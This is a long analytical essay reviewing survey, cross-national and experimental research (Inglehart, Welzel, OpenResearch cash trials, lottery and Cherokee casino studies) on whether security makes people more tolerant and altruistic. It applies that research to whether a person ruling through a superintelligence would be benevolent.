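Inglehart saw insecurity behind Kuwait's high incomes. These countries also may not have been rich for long enough, though this is less convincing for Kuwait and Qatar, where most adult citizens were born after the oil money began to arrive. Jackson and Medvedev suggest that Islam may have become central to Arab identity after colonial rule, and that wealth may have given people the confidence to emphasise it.

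Another reason, according to Welzel's theory, is that oil can make a country rich without giving most of its people the independent income, education and connections that would make freedom useful to them. In this respect, a world run by a post-scarcity ruler would be more like an oil monarchy than like Sweden, because its wealth, like the monarchy's, would come from a source that one person or family controls. How the rulers of oil states behave is a separate matter from what their subjects believe.

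The United States is unusually religious for a rich country, but it fits the theory better on other measures. By 2006, postmaterialists outnumbered materialists there by 2 to 1, a larger lead than in Western Europe. However, the American score for emancipative values was .51, below West Germany's .60 and Britain's .56. Norris and Inglehart attributed American religiosity to inequality and a thin welfare state, which leave many people exposed if they fall ill or lose their jobs.

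On a map of basic values that included religion, Inglehart and Welzel found that university-educated Americans were 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as from other Americans. If personal insecurity were the whole explanation, the two educated groups should have been similar, because both are among the safer people in their country. Inglehart could reply that a person's sense of security depends partly on how secure everyone else feels. But then there is less reason to expect much from one person's own safety, because even very safe people would go on sharing the outlook of those around them.

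East Asia's rich societies are secular, but they are less accepting of homosexuality, abortion and divorce than that would suggest. After allowing for secular values and civil rights, Alexander and colleagues found that East Asian countries scored about .17 lower than others on a scale from 0 to 1. They attribute this to Confucianism. Elsewhere, the traditional rules about sex and family weakened along with the religion that upheld them, but in East Asia the rules never depended much on religion and could outlast it.

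The .17 means only that countries in one region score lower than the model predicts. It doesn't measure Confucian belief, and other things these countries share could explain the lower scores. Alexander and colleagues also found no sign, after accounting for other changes, that acceptance was rising more slowly in East Asia. So acceptance there may be rising as it did in the West, but from a lower starting point, which would be easier to reconcile with Inglehart than Hong Kong is.

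### The backlash and the return of insecurity

In the 2010s, parties hostile to immigration gained votes across much of the rich world, Britain voted to leave the European Union, and Americans elected Donald Trump. If security makes people tolerant and these societies were among the most secure in history, this should not have happened.

Inglehart and Norris answered that why people backed such parties was a separate question from why the parties were so much stronger than they had been thirty years earlier. Supporters were mostly reacting against cultural change, and older people, who had grown up less secure, had always been more likely to back these parties. But that could not explain the parties' rise, which Inglehart and Norris attributed to the return of insecurity. Economies had kept growing, but most of the gains had gone to those at the top, while many others had lost income or secure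 jobs.

A theory that attributes tolerance to security and intolerance to insecurity can fit almost any outcome unless researchers measure insecurity separately. In Inglehart's defence, he had described stagnant incomes and the stalled shift among young Europeans in 2008, before most of the populist victories. But the young, who had suffered much of the unemployment, were not the main supporters of populist parties.

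It is also unclear whether populations became less tolerant. Akaliyski and Welzel found no general conservative turn in Western values. Hungary and Poland, which both elected populist governments, had some of the sharpest rises in emancipative values in Europe, and later surveys up to 2020 showed the trend continuing across the EU. A party can gain votes without changing anyone's values if people who already held traditional views become angrier as the majority becomes less traditional.

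If lost income and insecure jobs caused the backlash, a ruler who could never lose their income or position would be free of its main cause. If people were instead angry because their values had lost standing, material safety would not have protected them from that anger, and a ruler who cared about being admired could feel it too.

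## Whether these values amount to benevolence

None of the twelve questions in Welzel's index of emancipative values is about giving, helping or making sacrifices. Some are about tolerance of how other people live, and others are about freedom and a say in public life, which a respondent may want mainly for himself. A man who never gives a stranger anything would still score well if he believed that divorce is justifiable, that women make good political leaders and that newspapers should print what they like.

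Tolerance would still have some value in a post-scarcity ruler. In the inequality *wB* > *c* + *d*, a tolerant ruler has a smaller *d*, because the ruler loses little enjoyment by letting people choose their own religion or partners. That would remove one of cousin_it's fears, that a ruler would force a creed on everybody. But tolerance doesn't change *w*, the weight the ruler gives to other people's welfare, so a tolerant ruler whose *w* was zero could still leave people without food.

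### Evidence that tolerance and care go together

Some scholars saw the rise of self-expression values as a rise in egoism. Welzel tested this in *How selfish are self-expression values?* (2010), using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's map of basic values. One axis runs from conservation (security, conformity and tradition) to openness to change, which includes wanting to direct one's own life. The other runs from self-enhancement (power and achievement) to self-transcendence, which covers concern for people close to oneself and for everyone else. Because valuing one's own freedom and caring about others are on different axes, a person can do a lot of one and little of the other.

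Welzel found that self-expression values were correlated with altruism on Schwartz's map, most clearly where those values were strong. They were also correlated with trust in people and with peaceful collective action. The result about trust depends on the measure, because Inglehart's original scale includes trusting people and signing petitions, which would partly build in a link with trust. The twelve-question index leaves both out. The altruism on Schwartz's map is self-reported. Respondents say how much they resemble someone who thinks it important to do something for the good of society, and they can say this without acting on it.

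For *World Values Survey Response and Behavior*, Kistler, Thöni and Welzel (2015) invited about 2,000 Germans who had just answered the World Values Survey to play online games for real money, and 252 did. In one game, two strangers each received 100 tokens and decided how many to put into a shared pool. The researchers multiplied the pool by 1.5 and split it equally, so for each token a player put in, that player lost 0.25 tokens and the partner gained 0.75. A player who cares only about how many tokens the two of them end up with should contribute if *w*, the weight the player gives the partner's tokens relative to their own, is more than a third.

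The average contribution was 55 tokens. Players one standard deviation higher on emancipative values gave about 3.5 tokens more, but this difference was not statistically significant. Emancipative and secular values together accounted for about 2 percent of the variation in contributions. People who said that most others can be trusted gave about 7 tokens more than people who did not.

Players with stronger emancipative values also promised more of their winnings to charity. This is closer to benevolence, because a donor gets nothing back. But the researchers paid only 13 players, drawn by lot, so most of the promises cost nothing.

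Another of the games is more relevant to security. Players acted as farmers and divided seven hours between planting, guarding their fields and stealing from a neighbour. Those with more secular values, which Welzel thinks grow out of existential security, planted more and guarded less, but they did not steal significantly less. If a secure ruler resembled these players, the ruler would spend less on guards but would be about as likely to take from subjects as before.

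The broadest evidence that security and kindness go together comes from comparing countries. In *Global Variation in Subjective Well-Being Predicts Seven Forms of Altruism*, Rhoads and colleagues (2021) compiled figures on giving money, volunteering, helping strangers, treating animals humanely, and donating blood, bone marrow and kidneys. The data covered 48 to 152 countries, depending on the behaviour. Countries with more of one behaviour tended to have more of the others, and all seven were more common where people were more satisfied with their lives. This held after the researchers accounted for wealth, health, education and shared cultural history.

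Wealth and health mattered too, apparently because they go with more satisfying lives. The link was stronger in individualist countries, where people value the freedom to pursue their own goals. This helps Inglehart and Welzel's case, since it suggests that valuing your own freedom doesn't make you care less about others. Giving a kidney to a stranger is also much better evidence of care than a survey answer, because the donor has clearly given something up.

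Two of the researchers, Rhoads and Marsh, discuss the causes in *Doing Good and Feeling Good* (2023). In Gallup surveys of about 1.4 million people, satisfied individuals were more likely to give, volunteer and help strangers in nearly every one of 161 countries, so the pattern isn't confined to national averages. But causation runs in both directions. In one experiment, people who had to spend $5 or $20 on somebody else ended up happier than people who spent it on themselves, so some of the correlation must come from generosity making people happy.

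Rhoads and Marsh also note that more people gave, volunteered and helped strangers in 2020 and 2021 than in the years before. The pandemic had made most people less safe, so on a simple reading of the security argument they should have helped others less. But there was also more need, and people could see it. A ruler separated from their subjects by machines might see much less of it.

Weiss-Sidi and Riemer (2023), in *Help others—be happy?*, raise a different worry about individualist generosity. They found that individualists tended towards what they call impure altruism, which is partly self-interested, while people in collectivist cultures focused more on the recipient. Someone receiving a blood transfusion has no reason to mind the donor's motive, but a post-scarcity ruler's motive might matter, because a ruler who helps people for the pleasant feeling could ask a superintelligence for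 the feeling alone.

### Where wealth brings freedom but not care

Korotayev, Zinkina and colleagues (2019), in *Human Values and Modernization*, ran an analysis like Inglehart and Welzel's using Schwartz's two axes and surveys from 2005 to 2014. Their initial results support Welzel, because countries with stronger self-expression values also tended towards self-transcendence, with a correlation of .64. However, the results differ when they compare regions.

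| Correlation with income per head | Europe | Asia and North Africa |
|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | +.86 | +.42 |
| Self-enhancement | −.65 | +.34 |

In both regions, people in richer countries cared more about novelty and directing their own lives. In Europe they also cared less about wealth and success relative to other people's welfare, while in Asia and North Africa they cared more about wealth and success. If development caused these differences, it made people value their own freedom more in both regions but made them less selfish only in Europe.

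The Asian result is fragile. Korotayev and colleagues left out the Gulf oil producers, and for self-enhancement they also left out Japan and Taiwan, which are rich and score about as low on it as Western Europe. Those two fit the pattern worst. They also suggest a more favourable explanation, that self-enhancement rises early in development and falls later. Korotayev and colleagues thought this could explain only part of the difference between Asia and Europe, because self-enhancement was still rising in Asia at incomes where it was already falling in Europe. They attributed most of the difference to differing civilisations.

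The survey's measure of care is also limited. It uses only one question for each of Schwartz's values, and in 2006 the one about helping asked about "the people nearby". Someone could agree with that completely without caring about anyone outside their village.

### Strangers and compatriots

In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked 63,788 people in 60 countries to divide an imaginary $1,000 between two other people who were equally well off. Respondents could not keep any of it. In some questions, the two recipients were a stranger from the respondent's own country and a relative, friend, neighbour or someone of the same religion or ethnic group. In another, they were a compatriot and a person from anywhere in the world. A respondent who always splits the money equally counts as a full universalist.

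In the model behind the survey, a person gives each other individual a weight α. With logarithmic utility, the stranger's share of the money is

α(stranger) / (α(friend) + α(stranger)).

This measures how evenly people spread their concern, not how much concern they have. A universalist who weights a friend and a stranger at 0.1 each splits the money equally between them. Someone who weights the friend at 0.6 and the stranger at 0.2 gives the stranger only a quarter of the money, but cares twice as much about the stranger as the universalist does.

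The average share for the more distant person ranged from about 26 percent in China, India and Israel to 46 percent in Ethiopia. Richer countries were, if anything, slightly less universalist (a correlation of −.24), though many psychologists had expected them to be unusually even-handed. This difference came entirely from choices within the country (−.43), and national income was unrelated to how people treated foreigners (−.01). Within countries, people with higher incomes were also a little less universalist.

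This does not contradict the blood and kidney figures, since people can give more in total and still favour their own. *Greater income and financial well-being are associated with higher prosocial preferences* reports that richer people tend to be more prosocial in most of 76 countries. But benevolence has to reach strangers too, so even-handedness is a large part of it. On this measure, the kind of security rich countries provide does not seem to make people more even-handed.

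Herd's cheapness argument holds up fairly well here. Suppose a ruler has the same logarithmic utility, gives their own consumption a weight of 1 and gives one stranger a weight of 0.001. The ruler will then give the stranger about a thousandth of their wealth, which is $50 out of $50,000 or $50 billion out of $50 trillion. The larger gift makes the stranger extremely rich, although the ruler's values haven't changed. The result depends on the weight being above zero, and on the ruler wanting nothing from the stranger that money can't replace.

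*National parochialism is ubiquitous across 42 nations around the world* (Romano, Sutter and colleagues, 2021) reports on 18,411 people who played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both players do best overall by cooperating but each gains by cheating. They played with compatriots, foreigners and partners of unknown nationality. People favoured compatriots to a similar degree in all 42 countries, however much their cultures differed. Countries with very different scores on Welzel's index therefore seem to favour compatriots to a similar degree.

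People also favoured compatriots when nobody could see their decisions. If they had done so only to look loyal, secrecy should have weakened the bias, so a ruler who no longer cared what anyone thought might well keep it. But cooperation in this game isn't pure altruism. Players may favour compatriots because they expect them to be more likely to cooperate in return, and a ruler who needs nothing from anybody would not have that reason.

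### Does a score mean the same thing everywhere?

Comparisons between countries assume that people with the same values get the same score wherever they live. Survey researchers call this measurement invariance. Suppose that an answer follows the rule

answer = *a* + *b* × value,

where *b* is how strongly the answer responds to the underlying attitude and *a* is the answer of someone who has none of it. A question is invariant if *a* and *b* are the same in every country. Now suppose *b* is 0.8 in two countries, but *a* is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other, perhaps because a translator chose a milder word for "justifiable". Two people who both have a value of 0.5 will answer 0.5 and 0.7, and the second country will look more tolerant than the first for no reason except the wording.

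In 2016 the political scientists José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the value scales built from the World Values Survey and concluded that they were not comparable across countries in this sense. Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, reached a similar conclusion about Welzel's index. He found that it mixes several kinds of value, which relate differently to political outcomes such as effective democracy. The questions on homosexuality, abortion and divorce were comparable across countries. So the part of the index that researchers can compare most safely measures tolerance of private choices, which differs from benevolence.

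Welzel and Inglehart replied that the critics had misunderstood the index. The critics treat the answers as signs of one underlying attitude, so they expect them to occur together. Welzel and Inglehart treat the index more like the Human Development Index, which has three parts because its designers decided that each counts as development. Nobody requires those parts to go together in the same way in every country.

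Welzel set out the consequences in a reply that one of his critics, Maksim Rudnev, posted as *Christian Welzel addresses my criticism*. His central idea, which he calls "compositional substitutability", is that two people or two countries can reach the same total by different mixtures of answers, and that these mixtures are interchangeable if equal totals have the same consequences. He judges the index by how well it predicts other things, such as democracy. He also argues that national averages are as real as individual answers and show clearer patterns, because averaging removes the random error in each person's answers.

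Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, replied that this kind of check assumes what it should establish, because correlating national scores with democracy already treats the scores as comparable. If *a* were higher in democracies, the scores would correlate with democracy even if people everywhere had identical values. They also thought Welzel had given too little reason for treating the index as a sum rather than a set of symptoms.

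In *Against the Mainstream* (2023), Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert responded that the standard tests raise false alarms. Survey scales have a top and a bottom, so when nearly every respondent disagrees that university matters more for boys, the answers hardly vary. They then can't correlate much with anything, even if everyone understood the question. Countries with very different averages will therefore fail the test for purely arithmetic reasons. Meuleman and colleagues had already objected that Welzel was ignoring statistical methods designed for scales with a few fixed answers.

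Welzel's team is right that crowding at the end of a scale can weaken correlations even when everyone understood the question. But that only shows that a failed test may be harmless in a given case. The point about circularity seems stronger, because good predictions cannot rule out a bias that is correlated with the predicted outcome.

Who is right matters less for a claim about one ruler than one might expect. If the critics are right, some of the gap between Sweden and Pakistan may come from the questionnaire, which weakens the evidence that security changes values. If Welzel is right, the national comparisons are sound, but for reasons that don't apply to individuals.

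Two people can both score 0.75 on the index if each gets full marks for equality and choice, but one also gets full marks for autonomy and zero for voice, and the other the reverse. This difference may well not matter in a population of millions, where neither person decides much alone, but it would matter a great deal in a ruler. The first would let people live as they pleased but give them no say in government, while the second would want them to have a say and to raise obedient children.

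Averaging many respondents' scores also doesn't make any one person's score more accurate. If random error puts each respondent about 0.15 from their true score, the average of 1,000 respondents will typically be off by only 0.15 / √1000, or about 0.005. A single ruler's score would still be off by about 0.15, which is as large as the whole rise in Japan's average between the early 1980s and the mid-2000s.

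### From countries to a single person

People commit the ecological fallacy when they assume that a pattern among groups also holds among the individuals in them. Take two countries with three inhabitants each.

| | Incomes | Tolerance, in the same order | Average income | Average tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 3, 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Country B | 5, 6, 7 | 7, 6, 5 | 6 | 6 |

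Country B is richer and more tolerant on average than country A. Comparing the two averages, tolerance rises by 0.75 units for each extra unit of income, but within each country it falls by one unit. A researcher who knew only the averages would expect the richest person in A to be 1.5 units more tolerant than the poorest, but that person is 2 units less tolerant. Pooling all six people would not reveal the mistake, because income and tolerance are still positively correlated (r = .63).

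This could easily happen if Country B had better schools and courts, which made everyone there more tolerant, while the rich in both countries disliked anything that might upset their position. A ruler who read only the averages would think getting richer had made them kinder.

In 2002 the political scientist Mitchell Seligson raised this objection to research like Inglehart's. Inglehart and Welzel answered that democracy is a characteristic of countries, not individuals, so national values can matter for democracy even if the same link does not appear among individuals. That is a fair defence of their work on democracy, but it doesn't apply to whether a ruler is kind, because that is a fact about one person.

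Real data do not always show this reversal. Happier countries and happier people tend to be more generous, and richer countries and richer people tend to be slightly less universalist. The results for education are closer to the example. Cappelen and colleagues found that in rich Western countries, graduates were more universalist than other people. In poor and middle-income countries they were less universalist, and in rich countries outside the West there was no clear difference.

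Even a pattern among individuals in the same country comes from comparing different people. The richest person in country A may have been intolerant before getting rich, or may have got rich by being ruthless. Finding out whether safety changes people requires comparing the same people before and after they become safe.

### Other causes of the national pattern

Safe countries differ from unsafe ones in many other ways, and some of these may explain much of what Inglehart attributed to security. Education is an obvious candidate, but its effect is hard to separate from that of security because Alexander and colleagues had to use literacy as one of their proxies for a secure upbringing. But if schooling made people care about strangers in general, graduates in poor countries should be more universalist than their neighbours. Either Western universities teach something different or they attract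 a different kind of student.

There is better evidence that democracy fosters these values. Korotayev and colleagues cite Sirianne Dahlum and Carl Henrik Knutsen, who found that living under democracy strengthens self-expression values, but that these values neither bring about democracy nor sustain it. They also cite Viktoria Spaiser and colleagues, who found that democratic rights came before the rise in emancipative values.

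Cappelen and colleagues looked for the same effect on universalism. The difference between how long old and young people have lived under democracy varies by country, so the researchers could check whether age groups with more experience of democracy were more universalist than their age and country alone would predict. They also compared migrants who live in the same country but come from countries with different levels of democracy. In both comparisons, people with more experience of democracy were more universalist. This finding is less solid than their others because some respondents seemed to have given their answers the wrong way round, and the comparison by age is statistically significant only if the researchers correct those answers.

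If democracy is the cause of these values, a post-scarcity ruler would be safer than any democratic citizen but would have abolished that cause. An heir born after the takeover would have no experience of democracy.

Religion and family structure may be even older influences. Inglehart and Oyserman (2004) describe the argument that Protestantism and civic emancipation gave Western societies institutions that favour individual choice. Cappelen and colleagues found less universalism where extended families had traditionally been close-knit, and where farmers had relied on irrigation, which takes a lot of cooperation among neighbours. They suggest that people came to care about those whose cooperation they needed. This explanation weakens the hope for a kind ruler, because a post-scarcity ruler would need nobody's cooperation.

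Finally, some of the values may have come before the wealth. Kistler and colleagues cite research by Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer, who found that economies grew faster and invested more where people trusted one another and disapproved of cheating. Trust could plausibly have caused the growth, since strangers who trust each other can trade and lend more easily, but the correlation cannot show which came first. To the extent that trust made countries rich and safe, there is less reason to think that making a distrustful person safe would make them trusting.

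## Experiments that make people safer or richer

When researchers choose at random who becomes safer or richer, they can rule out the possibility that people's values led to their security. The groups start out alike on average, so if they later differ by more than chance would produce, the safety or the money must be the reason. Nobody can make people completely safe, but psychologists have asked people to imagine being so, and lotteries, a casino and a large American trial have paid out real money.

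### Imagining invulnerability

In *Superheroes for change*, Napier, Huang and colleagues (2018) came closest to putting people in the position of a post-scarcity ruler. Half of their participants imagined having a superpower that protected them from all physical harm. The other half imagined being able to fly, which is also a pleasant and unusual power but wouldn't make them much safer.

The first experiment had 145 participants, two thirds of them women, according to Pacific Standard's *How Fear of a Physical Threat Can Foster Social Conservatism*. After reading about their superpower, participants wrote a few sentences about how they felt, then named their political party and reported how liberal or conservative they were on social and economic issues. Republicans who imagined invulnerability called themselves less socially conservative than Republicans who imagined flying. The gap between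 Republicans and Democrats on social issues was less than half as large among those who imagined invulnerability. Economic views did not differ in this way.

In the second experiment, 128 people responded to four statements about social change and inequality. According to The Independent, one statement was about reluctance to make large changes to the social order, and another was about whether it is acceptable for some groups to have better chances in life than others. Conservatives who imagined being invulnerable were less resistant to change, but the researchers detected no difference in their acceptance of inequality. Liberals gave much the same answers whichever power they imagined.

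Even taken at face value, the experiments suggest only that safety makes some people more tolerant. They do not suggest that it makes them more willing to share. Tolerance lowers *d* in the inequality *wB* > *c* + *d*. Accepting that some groups have worse chances is closer to a low *w*, and the experiments did not reliably change participants' views on that.

The samples were also small. When two groups of *n*₁ and *n*₂ people answer a question, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about

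√(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

standard deviations, and the usual margin of error is about twice that. If 60 of the 145 participants were Republicans, half in each condition, the margin was about half a standard deviation either way. That is wide enough for the true effect to be much smaller than the one the researchers saw. They also asked about party after the superpower story. If imagining invulnerability led a few moderate people to call themselves Republicans, or a few Republicans to stop, the two groups of Republicans were no longer quite comparable.

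Apparently no other team has published a repeat of the experiment. When laboratories jointly repeated other studies in which a brief suggestion was supposed to change people's attitudes or behaviour, they mostly failed to get the original results. Imagining a superpower is a more deliberate exercise than most of those suggestions, but the failures are a reason for caution.

A few minutes of imagination can show, at most, that some adults' stated views depend on how safe they feel at that moment. Napier and colleagues wrote that the change lasts as long as the feeling does. A ruler protected by a superintelligence might feel safe for life, so the change could last that long too. But people get used to their circumstances, and a ruler who had been invulnerable for ten years might no longer notice being invulnerable.

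### Whether danger makes people conservative

Napier's team cited a consistent association between feeling threatened and political conservatism, and proposed that feeling safe should have the opposite effect (introduction reproduced in Bownds, 2017, *How to turn conservatives into liberals*). Later research suggests that the association is much less consistent.

*The Association Between Threat and Politics Depends on the Type of Threat* (Brandt, Turner-Zwinkels and colleagues, 2020) compared six kinds of threat with five political beliefs, using World Values Survey answers from 60,378 people in 56 countries and territories. Of the 30 possible links, nine showed more threatened people to be more left-wing, six showed them to be more right-wing, and 15 were not significant. These counts leave out how people placed themselves on the left or right, and include a link if it appeared on at least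 one of the two questions in each area.

| Threat | Economic views of more threatened people | Cultural views of more threatened people |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | More left-wing | More right-wing |
| Going without food, medicine or income | More left-wing | More right-wing |
| Losing a job or failing to get one's children a good education | More left-wing | More left-wing |
| Trouble in the neighbourhood | More left-wing | No link |
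| The police | No link | More left-wing |
| Government surveillance | More right-wing | No link |

Napier's result fits the first row, because people who worried more about violence were more culturally conservative. But worry about violence and poverty also went with left-wing economic views. If fear causes both, people who stop fearing violence and poverty should become more tolerant and also less interested in reducing inequality.

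It is uncertain whether fear causes any of these views, because the survey questioned each person only once and people's politics may influence what they worry about. The links varied by country. On a left-right scale from 0 to 1, the Americans most worried about violence placed themselves .13 further to the right than the least worried, while in Kazakhstan the most worried were .10 further to the left. Brandt and colleagues tried to explain such differences with 26 national characteristics, including wealth, inequality and the quality of government, but only 45 of their 780 tests gave a significant result.

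Experiments that frighten people show similarly narrow effects. *Does Threat Exposure Increase Conservatism?* reports four such experiments, with 3,872 participants and 26 measures of conservatism. Reading about Islamist terrorism made people favour tougher counterterrorism policies but did not make them more conservative in general. Other threats did not reliably produce even a narrow effect.

*An anger based framework for understanding terrorism driven shift* (2025) reports three further experiments with 2,395 participants, which suggest that anger matters more than fear. According to WashU's *Research shows anger, not fear, shifts political beliefs* (2025), angry participants wanted more aggressive military policies towards Islamists but did not change their views on abortion, big business or Mexicans. In earlier work, one of the researchers reminded people of dangers to their health care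 or the environment, and they became angry and more liberal on those subjects.

If danger rarely changes people's outlook in general, there is less reason to expect that safety will. A defender of Napier could reply that most adults already live with some background fear, so adding a little more may do nothing, while removing all of it could still matter. Only Napier's experiments have tried to remove that fear.

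The findings about anger also complicate Herd's claim that rulers behave badly because they are in danger. A ruler who has spent thirty years fighting rivals may be angry at particular people and groups, and safety would not necessarily end that anger.

### A thousand dollars a month for three years

OpenResearch, an American non-profit, ran the largest test of what extra income does to people's outlook. It recruited 3,000 adults aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Illinois and Texas. A lottery gave 1,000 of them $1,000 a month for three years. The other 2,000 received $50 a month, mainly to keep them answering the surveys. The average household had an income of slightly under $30,000 a year before the study, so the larger payments raised a typical household's income by about 40 percent. Participants knew that the money did not come from the government.

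Broockman, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, found no effect of extra income on whether people voted or took part in politics. Political preferences largely stayed the same, as did trust in government, hostility between parties and support for democracy. Richer Americans usually vote more and are more conservative on economic questions, but the researchers could rule out effects large enough for income alone to explain those differences.

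The null results are informative because the trial was large. With groups of 1,000 and 2,000 people, the formula above gives a standard error of about 0.04 standard deviations and a margin of error of about 0.08. These figures don't account for missed surveys or for statistical adjustments that improve precision. An effect a quarter as large as the margin of error in Napier's first experiment would have been clearly visible.

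OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that the payments did raise people's ratings of other racial groups, by about 2 points on a scale from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Ratings of their own racial group rose by about as much, and they also felt warmer towards their state's governor. The researchers attribute this to good mood, which makes people like nearly everyone slightly more. If the payments had made people's values more universalist, ratings of other groups should have risen more than ratings of their own.

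Tolerance may have risen slightly too. The analysis plan, *The causal effects of sustained unconditional cash transfers*, included questions about same-sex marriage, abortion, immigration and transgender people to measure social conservatism. In an interview with the broadcaster Chris Hayes, Broockman said that "if you squint" there was perhaps a little evidence of more liberal views on social issues. That agrees with Inglehart and Napier, but the effect was very small at best.

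Attitudes to work shifted in the other direction. Recipients worked slightly less than the control group, yet they seemed more inclined to see work as a duty, and somewhat more of them supported work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance for the poor. Broockman thought they might have wanted to show interviewers that they were not idle. But some also credited their own work ethic for what they had achieved with the money, and doubted that others would have used it so well. If the effect is real, it is discouraging for Herd's case. These people knew they had been lucky, and a ruler who had fought for thirty years to reach the top would find it much easier to believe that the position was deserved.

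The payments also made people give more. OpenResearch's *The Financial Gift That Keeps on Giving* reports that recipients spent $22 a month more than the control group on helping others, an increase of 25 percent. Most of the help described in interviews went to family and friends. One man sent $50 to $65 a month to a homeless friend in Tunisia until the friend found somewhere to live.

How generous the $22 looks depends on the comparison. The control group must have been giving about $88 a month, so recipients gave about 25 percent more. Their incomes were up to 38 percent higher than the control group's, so their giving rose by somewhat less than their income. However, they did not spend most of the money straight away, and their total spending rose by only $310 a month, according to OpenResearch's *Key Findings* (2024) on spending. If a typical household had been spending about $2,500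 a month, that was a rise of 12 percent, about half the percentage rise in giving.

Neither comparison shows that recipients cared more about other people. A household that pays for rent and food first will give away a growing share of its budget as it gets richer, even if its values stay the same. Relatives also asked for help more often when they knew about the payments, so some recipients kept the money secret. One woman who paid her father's bills wondered when she could get on with her own life.

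An earlier experiment in Finland came closer to testing security alone. For two years, 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people received €560 a month, without conditions, in place of ordinary unemployment benefits. This made their income more dependable without making them much richer. They reported less stress and more trust than the control group, according to the American analysis plan. But few people answered the survey, and during the experiment the government made the control group's benefits harder to keep. So the difference could have come partly from the control group losing trust.

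Hayes wondered whether $1,000 a month was too little and $5,000 would have transformed people. Broockman had not tested that, but he guessed "kind of the opposite". He expected extra money to matter more in poor countries, because even relatively poor Americans live well enough that their politics is already largely about values. Molteni suspected a similar threshold for religion. If Broockman is right, the recipients were already past the point where more security changes people's outlook, and so is anyone likely to control a superintelligence.

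### Lottery winners

Lotteries give people larger sums and let them keep the money. Ticket buyers are not typical of the population, so researchers usually compare winners of large prizes with winners of small ones.

Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000. Those who had won more were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to redistribution, but their prizes had little effect on their broader views about inequality or the government's duty to protect people from hardship. Of four general questions about social hierarchy, only the one about whether people in high positions have special abilities came close to a significant result, according to Bet On It's *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?*.

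Nattavudh Powdthavee and Andrew Oswald's *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?* found a larger shift in Britain. The data covered thousands of people and lottery prizes of up to £200,000, according to Marginal Revolution's *Does money make lottery winners more right-wing?* (2014). Winners tended to switch their support to a right-wing party and become less egalitarian, and those who won more moved further.

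Swedish winners also turned against taxes on wealth, property and inheritances. The effect faded as they spent the money, and researchers found no sign that winning had changed their moral values. One would expect this if *w* stayed the same and only the winners' interests changed. People with nothing to leave can easily support an inheritance tax, but a large win gives them money to lose until they have spent it.

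The lottery winners' views may reflect self-interest rather than meanness brought on by sudden security, because the winners were rich enough to pay these taxes and not powerful enough to avoid them. A post-scarcity ruler would pay no tax and lose nothing by favouring equality among their subjects, so they would have no financial reason to oppose redistribution. The lottery studies are therefore stronger evidence against Herd's claim that security improves people than against his argument that such a ruler would give up little by being kind.

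The money did not make the winners more egalitarian, but it does seem to have made them feel safer. A separate Swedish study, which the American analysis plan cites, found that they took fewer drugs for mental health problems, particularly anxiety.

### Children who became safer

The socialization hypothesis holds that people form their basic values before adulthood. If so, experiments on adults were likely to find little change in values, and the same money should have a larger effect on children's values.

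In the 1990s, a Cherokee tribe in North Carolina opened a casino and began sharing the profits among its members, which gave each adult about $4,000 a year. Researchers were already following a group of local children, some from Cherokee families and some not. This let them compare the Cherokee children's development after the payments began with that of neighbours whose families received nothing.

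Randall Akee and colleagues reported in 2018 that children whose families received the money became more conscientious and more agreeable as teenagers, and that those who had started out worst gained the most. Agreeableness, the tendency to be considerate and cooperative, is fairly close to benevolence. Of all the studies of money, this one most strongly supports the idea that security can make people kinder.

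The payments also affected voting. *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* reports that children from the poorer families voted more often as adults, but the parents' voting did not change, whatever their income had been. Parents and children lived in the same households and benefited from the same money, which had no fixed end date, unlike the payments in OpenResearch's trial. The socialization hypothesis predicts this difference between parents and children. However, voting does not measure kindness, and nobody seems to have checked whether the parents became more agreeable.

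How the payments changed children matters for the heir to a post-scarcity ruler. Akee and colleagues found that parents and children got on better after the payments began, and suspected that this was why the children changed. *The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar response in OpenResearch's trial, where the payments led some parents to spend more on their children and, by their own account, to supervise them more closely. If children become kinder because their parents are less harried, an heir has little to gain from the move to total security, because the ruler was already rich and still has the habits of someone who spent decades fighting rivals.

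A study in Kenya found no such change. Haushofer, Larreboure and colleagues (2023), in *Cash Transfers and Social Preferences of Children*, followed up a programme that gave $1,076 to randomly chosen rural households. Three years later they tested 4,022 children, using survey questions and games with real rewards. Children whose families received the money were not consistently more or less prosocial than the others. Neither were their neighbours' children, although some of the neighbours seemed less happy than before.

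This is weaker evidence against the Cherokee result than it might seem, because the Kenyan households were no better off than the others by the time of the tests. The children had grown up with a temporary improvement rather than lasting security. But the Kenyan researchers assigned the money at random and watched what children did in games, and the Cherokee researchers did neither. Anything else that changed for Cherokee families when the casino opened, such as new jobs nearby, could have contributed to the Cherokee result.

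### How rarely adults change

Adults do give different answers when researchers question them again, but an answer can change without a lasting change of mind. Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey (2020) separated the two using the General Social Survey, which interviewed the same Americans three times at intervals of about two years. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two:

third answer = *a* + *b* [*φ* × second + (1 − *φ*) × first].

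Suppose a man rates his approval of something at 3 out of 10 and two years later at 7. If he really changed his mind, his second answer will predict a third better than his first does, and *φ* is close to 1. If he has a settled opinion of around 5 and his answers vary with his mood, the first two answers predict the third equally well, and *φ* is about 0.5.

For most questions, the answers fitted the second pattern, in which people drifted away from their usual opinion and then returned to it. Lasting change was more common on a few prominent issues such as gay rights, where American opinion was moving quickly. This agrees with Inglehart's observation that even elderly people changed their minds about same-sex marriage once the majority had done so. It gives less reason to expect lasting change in a ruler who changes alone, since the adults in the survey who changed did so along with everybody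 else.

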